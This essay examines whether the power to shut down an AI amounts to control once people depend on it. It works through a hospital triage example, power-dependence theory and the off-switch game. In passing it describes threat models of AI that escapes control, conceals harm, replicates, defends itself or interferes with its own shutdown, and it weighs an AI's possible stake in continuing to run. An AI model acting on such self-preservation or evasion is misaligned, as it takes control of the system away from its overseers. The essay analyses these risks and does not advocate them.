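# Does the ability to shut down an AI amount to control when people depend on it?

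## What an off-switch does, and what control would require

The people who run an artificial intelligence (AI) system can usually stop it by ending the program, closing users' accounts, or cutting power to the computers. Many discussions of AI risk treat this ability as the last safeguard. An off-switch here means any reliable way to stop an AI system, from ending a single process to closing a data centre. The question is how much control an off-switch gives once people depend on the system.

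Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to book its operating theatres and handle triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. The system does the job well on the whole, and over a few years the hospital has let its scheduling clerks go and its old software lapse. The medical director then finds that the system places elderly patients too far down the list. The director has an off-switch that would stop the system immediately, but it is not obvious what good it does. Using it would delay operations, and some urgent cases would wait behind minor ones while nurses rebuilt the queue on paper.

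### The switches and who holds them

The idea of a kill switch comes from heavy industry, where refineries and chemical plants have had such equipment for decades. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a Georgetown University guide for policymakers, defines a kill switch or emergency shutdown system as something that lets an organisation quickly halt a process it believes is contributing to a harmful event.

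Different people can intervene in an AI system at different points. The smallest intervention is to interrupt a running program, such as an AI agent, which can carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher quoted in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), explained that specialists use "kill switch" to mean the ability to interrupt what an agent is doing. Whoever deployed the agent can do this by denying it computing power. The deployer is therefore the switch-holder, the person or body both able and entitled to use the off-switch.

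Many organisations do not run the models they use, but send requests to a provider, the company that runs the system and supplies it to others. A hospital that uses a provider can shut off only its own use, by no longer sending requests. The provider can revoke one customer's access or withdraw the service from every customer at once.

Below the software are the machines. In September 2026 Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, asked several specialists how one would stop a model at this level. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, thought a local cut-off "technically trivial": someone pulls out a cable. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested building the switch into the chips. Each data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities every minute, and would stop working if the message failed to arrive. This turns the usual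 arrangement round, since somebody must then act to keep the system running. (One suspects that a message due every minute would soon go out automatically.)

Governments have the weakest off-switch. For now, they would mostly need a court order to make a company use its own. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which the United States concludes that an AI system has escaped its deployer's control and that only a power cut would stop it. The paper finds that neither federal nor state officials could cut the electricity both quickly and lawfully. If the companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Even a successful cut might achieve little, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before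 the US Congress, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, but it was still in committee in mid-September 2026.

Thierry Poibeau of the French National Centre for Scientific Research told RTL Today that nobody has a switch for AI as a whole, because too many companies run too many different systems. In the same article, Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist in Canberra, says emergency shutdown is feasible for a centralised system that its operator fully controls. He says stopping everything is much harder when systems are decentralised and AI programs have permission to act on other software and machines.

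### Four conditions for using a switch

An off-switch does nothing until someone uses it. That person must be technically able to stop the system, have the authority to do so, know that it needs stopping, and be willing to accept the losses that stopping it would cause.

Public argument in the autumn of 2026 was mostly about the ability and authority to shut AI down. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected that lawmakers were asking for kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off or when that would be justified. Colgan and colleagues have nearly the opposite complaint, that the proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Both complaints can be right, since the person with legal authority to shut off the servers may not be the person with access to them.

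Knowledge is harder to secure by law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes intervention as a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide and then act. It acknowledges that the steps can overlap, and that a warning sign can trigger an automatic limit before anyone understands the cause. Delay still matters, because once other people and systems have acted on a harmful output, stopping the source prevents further damage but does not undo earlier damage. Nitzberg told Hall that the people in charge might have to decide before they had all the information. A hospital, for example, might have to shut down triage when it only suspects a problem.

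Willingness differs from the other three because improving the switch cannot provide it. Vermeer called the local cut-off trivial but said the incentives are "not aligned to use a kill switch if you had one", since a shutdown carries competitive and operational costs. Papernot expected the problem to grow as institutions automate more of daily life, because cutting computing power will stop legitimate work along with dangerous work, at a cost Papernot called "enormous".

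Six properties of an AI system can make it hard to unplug, and each strikes at one or more of these conditions:

- Its power may grow too fast for anyone to react in time.
- Its growing power, or the harm it does, may escape notice.
- It may have so much redundancy that no single stoppage ends it.
- It may replicate or spread, so that there is always more of it to find.
- It may have defences, whether weapons, propaganda or legal protection.
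- Other valuable things may depend on it.

Speed and concealment keep the switch-holder from knowing in time that the AI should be stopped. Redundancy and replication remove the technical ability to stop it, and defences can do the same or just make an attempt harder. Dependence makes the switch-holder less willing to stop the AI because of the damage that would follow, and it gives everyone who would suffer that damage a reason to oppose the switch-holder. "We can always unplug it" is therefore doubtful, because "we" assumes an agreement that may not exist. A hospital's director, surgeons, patients and insurers do not all agree on what would justify an afternoon without triage, and neither do the other hospitals that use the same provider.

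We assume from here on that the system stops when the switch-holder uses the switch. A model might also interfere with its own shutdown, but that is a separate problem with its own technical literature. The assumption is generous, given what Colgan and colleagues found about the power grid, but it isolates the effect of dependence, because whatever weakness remains in the switch-holder's position cannot come from the switch failing.

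The medical director has formal power, which is the recognised ability and right to stop a system. Effective power is the ability to get the outcome one wants from the system without consequences one would be unwilling to accept. Whether the director also has effective power depends on what control requires beyond the ability to stop the system.

### Why stopping is weaker than steering

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An off-switch only lets people shut a model down. Directing and modifying it require other tools, and Barrett and colleagues list several that might be available while a system is in use: updating the model's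 standing instructions, bringing in a new or retrained model to manage one that misbehaves, and adding safeguards to the interface through which software reaches the model. They also list emergency shutdown, for extreme cases. A provider will normally have all of these tools, but a hospital that buys the service may have only emergency shutdown.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers rarely define control before discussing its loss. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone wants. Goals do not count if they would come about anyway, like the sun rising, or if only luck could deliver them, like winning a lottery. This definition does not require command over a machine. They give the example of a farmer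 who brings in a great harvest but stays hungry because of being unable to cook.

They name four requirements for control. The controller must be able to set and revise goals, and needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The controller also needs enough different responses to deal with the different disturbances that get in the way, which cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback, calls requisite variety. Finally, the goals of the organisation's parts must fit together well enough. By these criteria, an off-switch is a single intervention with two positions, on and off, which are too few for the range of problems a hospital can face.

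A weakness of Chin and colleagues' definition is that what counts as plausible and as reliable depends on the context and on whoever sets the goals. A hospital that gradually lowered its goals to match whatever the system delivered would always meet them, and would look fully in control. Chin and colleagues partly address this by counting the replacement of productive goals with unproductive ones as a way of losing control, but somebody still has to judge which goals are productive. The definition is useful because it makes control relative to a particular party and level, so one can say that the provider is in control while the hospital is not.

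A little arithmetic shows how far a bare veto falls short. Write *u* for the value that the switch-holder puts on an outcome, *x* for what the system does now, and *f* for what happens when the system stops and the fallback takes over, the fallback being whatever else can do the work: staff, older software or another system. Someone who has only an off-switch can obtain

max { *u*(*x*), *u*(*f*) },

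the better of two outcomes, neither of which they designed. Someone who can steer obtains the largest value of *u* over everything that the system could be made to do.

In the hospital example, suppose the present ranking of patients is worth 60 points to the director, a corrected ranking would be worth 90, and paper lists would be worth 20. These numbers are invented. The switch lets the director choose between the present ranking and paper lists, but not the corrected ranking. The director is right to leave the system on, and will do so whatever it does, as long as the result stays above 20. The outage cost, meaning what people who rely on the system lose when it stops, even after using their fallback, is 60 minus 20, or 40. If the hospital had kept its clerks and could run the schedule by hand at 55, the outage cost would be only 5, and the director would switch the system off if its value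 fell below 55.

So the switch limits how bad things can get, and that limit depends on how good the fallback is. If the system began to endanger patients more than the paper lists would, the director would stop it. This protection is worth having, and people whose main fear is catastrophe may want little more from a switch. But the switch doesn't let the director choose among outcomes better than the fallback, so the corrected ranking, at 90, is still out of reach.

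Repeated vetoes arguably add up to steering, because the hospital can keep shutting down the system and demanding a new version until it gets a good one. This works if someone keeps supplying new versions and the hospital can cope without the system in the meantime. The switch is then a means of bargaining with the provider, and its strength depends on whether the hospital or the provider can hold out longer.

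How an AI stops also matters. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car halts at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because it has decided that the passenger would benefit from exercise. An off-switch gives explicit control. Its usefulness depends on whether the AI can safely stop at that moment, and as people depend more on the AI, an immediate stop is more often dangerous.

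*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes power over someone from power to do things. Power over someone, a notion that goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl, is roughly the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, and Bales concentrates on the capacity to build a flourishing life. The director has something like power over the scheduling system, but the hospital wants the power to treat patients in the right order, and using the switch would reduce that power. Bales calls undermining people's power to live well "incapacitation" and discusses it in a setting where AI systems have seized power. In the hospital, the director would cause the incapacitation by pulling the switch, even though nobody has seized power.

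Bales also points out that power over others can exist without anyone exercising it, so an unused switch should be interpreted with care. If nobody has used a switch in ten years, its holder may have had no cause for complaint, or may have depended on the system too much to shut it down. These cases look the same from outside. To tell them apart, we have to ask what the holder would do if the system began to behave in a way they disliked, and whether they would end up with what they wanted.

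### Where the claim about dependence comes from

The worry that people might become too dependent on machines to use the off-switch is older than today's AI. Its best-known statement comes from Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs. In 1995, as *The Unabomber's Ethics* recounts, he sent his manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future", to two US newspapers and threatened to kill again unless it was published. Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, quotes at length Kaczynski's warning that people will come to rely on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

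The inventor Ray Kurzweil reproduced the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where readers learn only after turning the page that Kaczynski wrote it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, found it there and quoted it in full in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but said this did not refute the argument.

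In this argument, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. Society meanwhile grows more complex, until humans are no longer able to make the decisions that keep it running. At that point, according to the passage, the machines are "in effective control", and nobody can turn them off because everybody depends on them. The argument doesn't require that machines seize power or that the public surrender it.

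The early steps are plausible, and the hospital has already taken a few of them, but they do not establish the conclusion. If people cannot bear to stop a system, the off-switch no longer helps them get their way, but that does not mean the system is getting its own way. No large city could bear to shut off its water for a month, yet engineers and officials still direct the supply by other means. Calling shutdown suicide also assumes that everyone stops every machine at once with nothing to fall back on, whereas most real decisions concern one system, some of its users and a fallback of some quality. The passage also describes a second possibility, in which a tiny elite keeps control of the large systems. That version leaves open who benefits when the public cannot do without the machines.

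Risk analysts have since made a more modest version of the claim. Barrett and colleagues use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst names the losses to prevent, maps the controllers and the processes they control, asks how each control action could be unsafe, and then looks for causes. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it when it is needed, gives it when it is not needed, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. Under this scheme, failing to shut down a system when needed is the same unsafe result whether the switch is broken or nobody dares to use it; only the cause differs.

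According to Barrett and colleagues, the second cause lies in how the controller chooses actions. Human controllers may see that they ought to take a system offline and still be unwilling, because they depend on it. The dependence can be economic, where revenue relies on the system; operational, where critical services do; political, where powerful investors resist any limit on their returns; or psychological, where decision-makers who have staked their reputations on a project are slow to admit that it has gone wrong. Psychological dependence affects what controllers know as well as what they are willing to do, so the four conditions are less separate in practice than in the analysis. The analysis is limited as evidence because it lists ways control could fail and applies them to an imaginary intelligence agency, without estimating how often any of them happens.

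Sienicki and Sienicki come closest to distinguishing formal from effective power. They write that an organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, while intervention becomes harder because there is no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, because independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work and rehearsed handovers all make the system easier to interrupt. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, went further in RTL Today, suggesting that talk of kill switches encourages the misleading idea that an AI has a will of its own, when growing dependence is the more concrete risk.

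These analyses give no way to tell how much dependence is too much. Sienicki and Sienicki write the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors: whether people can locate the process, observe it and isolate its parts, whether anyone has effective authority, how much important functions depend on the system, and how much independent fallback exists. They say that this is not a calibrated index and that they have not specified the function. Even fallback can help or hinder intervention, since spare capacity keeps a service running during a shutdown, but extra copies of a dangerous process make it harder to stop. Placing a hospital on such a scale would require knowing what it stands to lose and where else it could turn, which is roughly how the sociologist Richard Emerson defined dependence between people in 1962.

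## How to measure who depends on whom

Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that power belongs to a relation between two parties, each of which can be a person or a group, so saying that someone has power is empty unless we add over whom. People often speak of power as something a person has, like money or height, and he thought this mistake had held back the whole subject. Researchers who made it would go into a town, look for the powerful people and rank them. But someone who dominates one neighbour may give way to another, and the results often can't be ranked because A prevails over B, B over C, and C over A.

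A hospital and the provider of its triage system are parties in this sense. Neither is powerful in general. An organisation can be weak towards its suppliers and strong towards its buyers, as Scott and Davis point out in a textbook chapter, *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?* A hospital with no influence over its AI provider may still be the one customer that a local laundry needs to stay in business.

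### From dependence to power

Emerson derived power from dependence. One party, A, depends on another, B, when B can help or hinder A in getting something A wants. This dependence, written Dab, rises with A's motivational investment, or how much A cares about the goals B helps it reach, and falls with the availability of those goals elsewhere. Goals include benefits A gets without consciously seeking them, so a hospital can depend on a system for things nobody there has noticed it doing.

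An alternative reduces dependence less if it is difficult or expensive to use. Emerson compared this with opportunity cost in economics. Employees with other job offers depend less on their current employer, as long as taking one of those jobs wouldn't mean, say, a long commute. For the hospital, old scheduling software that still runs is a poor alternative if nobody remembers how to use it.

A's power over B, written Pab, is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson's central claim is that this equals B's dependence on A, and that the same holds in the other direction:

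Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

A's power over B is a potential that shows only when A demands something B would rather not give. It can extend beyond the dealings that created it. Emerson wrote that if someone depends on another person for love and respect, that person may be able to draw them into crime. Likewise, a provider whose system runs a hospital's triage could press for a higher price, or for patient records that the hospital would normally refuse to share.

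Emerson wrote of direct and inverse proportion, but claimed to specify only the directions of the relationships and called the exact form of the function an empirical question. Two experiments that he reported briefly give some support for the directions. People conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less if other groups would accept them. However, conformity to a group is quite different from a hospital's dealings with a supplier, and these results do not establish the exact form of the function.

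Emerson suspected that availability is the decisive factor in what groups come to value. A baseball team may value its pitcher more than its centre fielder because good pitchers are hard to find, regardless of how much each contributes to winning. If he is right, people can depend heavily on a system that is only moderately useful, such as a scheduling program after the clerks who used to do the scheduling have gone.

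### Advantage and cohesion

Each party may depend on the other, so every relation has two dependence figures, Dab and Dba. Emerson combined them in two ways. The power advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A, or Pab minus Pba. The cohesion of the relation is the average of Dab and Dba, though Emerson added that this definition could be refined. Later writers often speak of mutual dependence rather than cohesion, and measure it by the average or the sum.

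When two parties have equal power over each other, neither has an advantage, but each remains subject to the other's power. Emerson compared two casual friends with Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, who committed a notorious murder together in Chicago in 1924. Both relations could be perfectly balanced, but casual friends can refuse each other and lose little, whereas Leopold and Loeb each had a profound hold on the other. Emerson thought it might even make sense to say that the relation controlled them both.

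Companies can also depend on each other. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, give the example of General Motors and Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies. General Motors could not easily buy as many bodies from anyone else, and Fisher sold most of its output to General Motors. Each had power over the other, and one could gain power without the other losing any.

A table of made-up values in Emerson's paper, used there to explain how status arises in groups, shows that power advantage and average dependence can vary independently. The group has five members. It depends on its most valued member at a level of 5, and that member depends on the group at a level of 1. These values are reversed for the least valued member. The group's power advantage ranges from −4 to 4 across the five members, but the average dependence is 3 for all of them. By the last stage of the table, after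 the parties have adjusted through what Emerson called balancing operations, the power advantage is zero for every member and the average dependence ranges from 5 down to 1.

Whoever holds the off-switch needs to know both how evenly the two sides depend on each other and how much. Suppose a hospital and its AI provider have equal power. If each depends on the other at a level of 1, either can end the arrangement tomorrow, but at a level of 90, neither can do so without great loss. Equal power may get the hospital a fairer contract, but it doesn't reduce the loss from using the off-switch.

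### Why researchers had to separate them

For decades, research on companies did not separate how much two firms needed each other from how unequal that need was. Resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in 1978, applied Emerson's idea to organisations but combined the two in its main concept, interdependence. The theory held that firms try to manage their dependence on others, for instance by sharing directors, forming alliances or merging. According to Davis and Cobb, official US statistics made Emerson's idea easy to apply. Tables of what each industry buys from every other industry indicate how much is at stake, and figures on how much a few firms dominate an industry indicate how scarce the alternatives are.

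Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, measured mutual dependence and power imbalance separately in a study of mergers and acquisitions between industries among US public companies from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence was a key driver of these deals, while power imbalance was an obstacle to them. A single measure of interdependence would have combined these opposing effects and might have shown little effect of either. As Davis and Cobb summarise the argument about imbalance, the stronger firm has little wish to merge with a company that depends on it, because it would give up the advantages of being stronger.

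A later paper, Drees and Heugens's *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, pooled 147 studies of shared directors, alliances, joint ventures, mergers, and in-sourcing, where a firm starts to make for itself what it used to buy. Power imbalance and mutual dependence each had an average correlation of 0.10 with such arrangements, which is small and accounts for about one per cent of the variation. The opposite effects that Casciaro and Piskorski found may therefore be specific to mergers, or to how they measured imbalance. Researchers still had to measure the two separately to discover that their correlations were similar in the pooled studies.

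Emerson subtracted one party's power from the other's, whereas Casciaro and Piskorski, according to Wu and colleagues, divided the stronger party's power by the weaker party's. A ratio is convenient because it doesn't depend on the units used. But it is 30 both for a pair who would lose 60 and 2 and for a pair who would lose 0.6 and 0.02, so anyone who uses it needs a separate measure of how much is at stake.

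More relative power can leave a party worse off. In *Social Forces*, Piskorski and Casciaro argue that a stronger party takes a larger share of what an exchange produces, but that the parties then deal with each other less often, partly because the terms seem unfair. The more the two depend on each other, the faster this unfairness reduces their dealings. In a hypothetical example, two equal firms that do ten deals worth 100 each would get 500 apiece. If one grows stronger and takes 70 per cent, but the number of deals falls to six, it gets 420.

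Piskorski and Casciaro support the prediction with data on profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992. Figures for whole industries are indirect evidence about pairs of firms, an objection Davis and Cobb make to earlier research on resource dependence. They illustrate it with the 2008 US presidential election. Well over 90 per cent of African-American voters supported Barack Obama, yet across the states the correlation between the black share of the population and Obama's share of the vote was slightly negative. The proposed mechanism also works only if the weaker party can cut back its dealings. A hospital that consults a triage system every few minutes can hardly do that, though it could decline to buy the provider's next product.

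### The hospital in numbers

One way to quantify the hospital's position is to measure a party's dependence as the amount it would lose each day if the relationship ended. This is what the party gets each day while the relationship lasts, minus what it would get each day from its best alternative. For users of an AI system, this is the outage cost per day.

Suppose the hospital gets 100 units of value a day with the AI, after paying for it, and would get 40 a day with its fallback of clerks and paper lists. These numbers are again invented, and they are on a different scale from the medical director's points for rankings of patients. The hospital's dependence on the provider is 100 − 40 = 60. The provider earns 10 a day from the hospital and could replace 8 of that by selling to other customers, so its dependence on the hospital is 10 − 8 = 2.

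Emerson's equations give the provider a power of 60 over the hospital and the hospital a power of 2 over the provider. The provider's power advantage is 60 − 2 = 58, and the average dependence is (60 + 2) / 2 = 31. The calculation does not include who can shut the AI down. The hospital loses 60 a day and the provider loses 2, whichever of them ends the relation.

Suppose the hospital's fallback then decays because the remaining clerks retire and nobody trains new ones, so paper lists yield only 10 a day. The hospital's dependence rises to 90, the provider's advantage to 88 and the average to 46, even though the AI has not become more capable and the provider has done nothing to strengthen its position. Because the hospital was already the more dependent party, each unit its fallback loses adds one unit to the advantage and half a unit to the average.

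Dependence can also deepen while the advantage returns to its starting value. Suppose the provider then begins using the hospital's records to improve its products, which is worth 30 a day to it and which no other customer's records would allow. The provider's dependence rises from 2 to 32. Its advantage is 90 − 32 = 58, the same as at the start, but the average is now 61. Someone who tracked only the advantage would conclude that nothing had changed, although the two parties would now lose a total of 122 a day if they broke off, up from 62.

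These results depend on using subtraction, and Emerson left the exact function open. Suppose the provider were a small firm that could replace only 1 of the 10 it earns from the hospital. With the hospital's original fallback of 40, subtraction gives a dependence of 60 for the hospital and 9 for the firm. Taking Emerson's proportions literally means dividing what a party gets from the relation by what it could get elsewhere, which gives 100 / 40 = 2.5 for the hospital and 10 / 1 = 10 for the firm. Both formulas are consistent with Emerson's directions, but they give different answers about which party is more dependent.

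Both formulas are defensible, and Emerson denied that a theoretical concept has one proper measure. A firm about to lose nine-tenths of its income may well give in before a hospital that would lose three-fifths of the value in question, even though the hospital's loss is larger in absolute terms. Division is also more sensitive to a worsening fallback. The hospital's score rises from 2.5 to 10 as the fallback drops from 40 to 10, and it becomes infinite when the fallback yields nothing. Daily loss suits the off-switch question because it is what a switch-holder would have to accept each day, but it will understate the dependence of small parties with a lot at stake.

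### Finding the figures

No instrument in a hospital measures dependence directly, but researchers who study departments within organisations have at least worked out what to look for. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) treated an organisation as a system of interdependent units and traced each unit's power to the division of labour. On their theory, a department gains power by coping with uncertainty for the others, especially if its work is central and nobody else could easily do it. A triage system fits this description rather well, since it helps hospital staff cope with not knowing who will arrive at night.

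In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalled in 1989 that the project began with a textbook footnote about the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who had suggested that power goes to those who can control areas of uncertainty. The five researchers tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories, which suited them because they all had the same easily understood departments. Hickson reported clear results and thought the paper became popular because it put an intuitively obvious idea into a usable form.

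Medcof (1997), in *Strategic Contingencies and Power in Networks of Internationally Dispersed R&D Facilities*, defines substitutability as how far some other means, inside or outside the firm, could do a unit's work at a similar cost. Applied to an AI system, this is close to the fallback in the hospital example. The hospital could estimate it by running one ward without the AI for a shift and comparing how many patients the staff treated, and how well, with a normal shift.

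Pervasiveness is how much a unit deals with other units. For an AI system, one could count the departments and programs that send it data or act on its output. The triage list may feed into theatre bookings, bed allocation and orders for blood, so a trial shutdown in one ward would miss much of the trouble a full shutdown would cause. If the count is high, any estimate of the daily loss is probably too low.

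Medcof's immediacy is the time between a unit stopping work and the whole firm coming to a halt, which a single daily figure doesn't capture. Suppose the hospital would eventually lose 60 a day if either of two AI systems stopped. One sorts emergency patients and the other draws up staff rosters a month ahead. The emergency department would be in difficulty within an hour of losing the triage system, but losing the roster system would have little effect until the current roster ran out, so the hospital would have weeks to look for a replacement. A curve showing the loss on the first day, in the first week and so on would measure dependence better.

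*Organizational power and the information services department* reports that Lucas has already applied this theory to computing, in a study of the information services departments of three large multinational firms. Those departments were made up of people who could ask for a bigger budget, whereas a triage program might score highly on every measure without anyone using the resulting power. The measures also indicate only how badly the hospital needs the system, not what the provider would lose if the arrangement ended.

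Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, argue that a department's power within an organisation comes from its place in the workflow of the whole organisation, not from the balance of its exchanges with another department. Emerson would have agreed with part of this. In one of his examples, two children who have only each other to play with are equals until a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with two friends gradually comes to dominate the original playmate, although the change came from outside their friendship.

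The hospital's figures can change in the same way. Part of its fallback of 40 may consist of sending urgent patients to a neighbouring hospital. If the neighbour uses the same provider, and the provider withdraws the service from everyone, that part of the fallback fails just when both hospitals need it. The provider's figure of 2 also depends on how many hospitals leave. The provider can replace 8 of the 10 units it earns from a hospital when only that one leaves, but probably not when fifty leave at once. The hospital should therefore calculate its losses separately for a shutdown that affects only itself and for one that affects every customer.

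### If the other party is the AI

The figures change again if we treat the AI itself as the other party. Suppose the hospital runs the only copy of the system on its own machines, so that shutting it off ends the AI's operation entirely. The AI then has no alternative, and if we value its operation at 100 units a day, it would lose all 100.

| Other party | Its daily loss | Advantage over the hospital, fallback at 40 | Average dependence | Advantage over the hospital, fallback at 10 | Average dependence |
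|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 2 | 58 | 31 | 88 | 46 |
| AI with a stake in running | 100 | −40 | 80 | −10 | 95 |
| AI with no stake in running | 0 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 45 |

The hospital has the advantage over an AI that would lose 100 a day, by 40 at first and by 10 after the hospital's fallback has decayed. Something like this arithmetic may explain the feeling that people must be in charge of a machine they can switch off, since only they would survive the break.

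But the 100 is much less certain than the other numbers. Accountants could at least estimate what the hospital and the provider would lose, but nobody knows how to express in the same units what a program loses by not running. A value of 30 instead of 100 would give the advantage back to the AI. Emerson's definition of dependence also requires motivational investment, not just a lack of alternatives. An AI that has no stake in continuing to run has a dependence of zero, however final the shutdown, so the hospital has no power over it in Emerson's sense. It would be odd to say that such an AI has an advantage of 60, since it would have no use for one. The result therefore depends on whether an AI counts as a party with something to lose, which these measurements cannot settle.

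The hospital loses 60 a day if it switches the system off, or 90 once the fallback has decayed, whether or not it has an advantage over the AI.

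## How the cost of an outage weakens the threat of shutdown

Anyone who can shut down a system has to weigh the harm they expect if it stays on, *H*, against the loss from an outage, *C*. Someone who bears both will shut it down only if *H* is greater than *C*.

For the hospital, *C* started at 60 units a day. Suppose the system ranks elderly patients too low, causing 25 units of harm a day. The medical director leaves it on, and would still do so if the harm were 59. Once the fallback has decayed and *C* has risen to 90, the director will also tolerate a harm of 80, which would have been enough to justify a shutdown a few years earlier.

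In practice the director will rarely know *H*. If there is only some chance that the system is doing 300 units of harm a day, the expected harm is 300 times that chance. If the outage cost is 60, the director has to be more than 20 per cent sure of the harm before stopping the system, and if it is 90, more than 30 per cent sure. So dependence raises how much evidence people need before they act, and any real harm continues while they collect it.

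The rule also assumes that one person bears both losses, which is seldom true in a hospital. Everyone notices an outage within the hour and knows who ordered it, whereas patients harmed by a bad ranking may never find out. If the director feels all of the loss from an outage but only a third of the harm, the harm has to pass 180 a day before stopping seems worthwhile. The provider would lose only 2 a day by cutting the hospital off, but it loses nothing from the harm to patients unless a court penalizes it or a newspaper exposes it.

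### Lasting harm and a one-time cost

Comparing daily losses is misleading when a fault would do harm for years but the outage would end once the hospital had a replacement. Suppose the hospital could install an equally good system without the fault in 30 days, working on paper in the meantime. At 60 units of harm a day, the changeover would do 1,800 units of harm. A fault that does 4 units a day would do as much in 450 days. A hospital that expects to need triage for longer than that should replace the system.

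Waiting increases the loss from a changeover. If the fallback decays from 40 to 10 over 300 days, the daily loss during an outage rises by 0.1 each day, so each day of delay adds 3 to the loss from a 30-day changeover. A delay of 100 days therefore causes 400 in harm and adds 300 to the changeover loss. After 300 days, the changeover loss reaches 2,700.

A director who has to justify spending year by year may never make the changeover. In the first year it would cost 1,800 and prevent harm worth 1,460. A year later it would cost 2,700 and still prevent only 1,460 within the year, so the case for acting looks worse, even though the harm over five years comes to 7,300. Waiting can be sensible if the provider is about to fix the fault or a better replacement is coming, but only if the delay is worth more than 7 a day.

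People may lose their fallback faster when AI systems are reliable than when they are unreliable. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), people can protect themselves against AI failures by keeping abilities that do not depend on AI, but doing so has a cost. As failures become rarer relative to that cost, natural selection favours greater reliance, and people lose some of their capacity to penalise AI systems. The remaining risk of failure stops people from becoming completely dependent, but they may keep too little independence to control the AI, even though nobody decided to give up control. This is a theoretical result about what selection favours. A hospital can still choose to pay for a fallback, but it would have to justify the expense to its finance committee after, say, five years without an outage.

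### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), the best-known formal model of shutdown, examines when an AI would have a reason to leave its off-switch working. In the game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure of the value, *U*, that the human would place on a particular action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

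| The robot | Result if the human switches it off | Result if the human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes the action and waits | 0 | *U* |
| Acts at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

(When the robot doesn't wait, the human's choice makes no difference.)

A rational human who knows *U* will switch the robot off when *U* is negative and let it act when *U* is positive. Waiting therefore yields the better of *U* and 0, so on average it is at least as good as always acting or always shutting down. If the robot is unsure whether *U* is positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than either. Such a robot has no reason to disable its switch, because a human who presses it gives the robot accurate information about what the human wants.

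*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob defers to Alice by asking first, there is a 60 per cent chance that she agrees, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18, which is 8 more than booking at once.

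The result holds only if the human is reasonably good at choosing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler an off-switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to irrational humans by making the human's utility function random.

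### Putting a price on switching off

In the original game, switching off is worth 0. Within a single game this is only a choice of scale, because only the comparison between the action and being off matters. But it hides the effect of growing dependence, which makes being off worse. Other versions of the game can represent this effect. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) compares the robot's proposal with a status quo that has its own utility. In its example, the status quo is the best risotto recipe the human knows, and the robot proposes a new one.

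The following calculation is an addition to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game. Let 0 now be the value of a service that keeps running while the proposed action makes no difference, and let switching off be worth −*C*. A rational human then switches the robot off only if *U* is below −*C*. Deferring to the human is worth

E[max(*U*, −*C*)],

where E means the average over everything *U* might be. The gain over acting at once is

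E[max(0, −*C* − *U*)].

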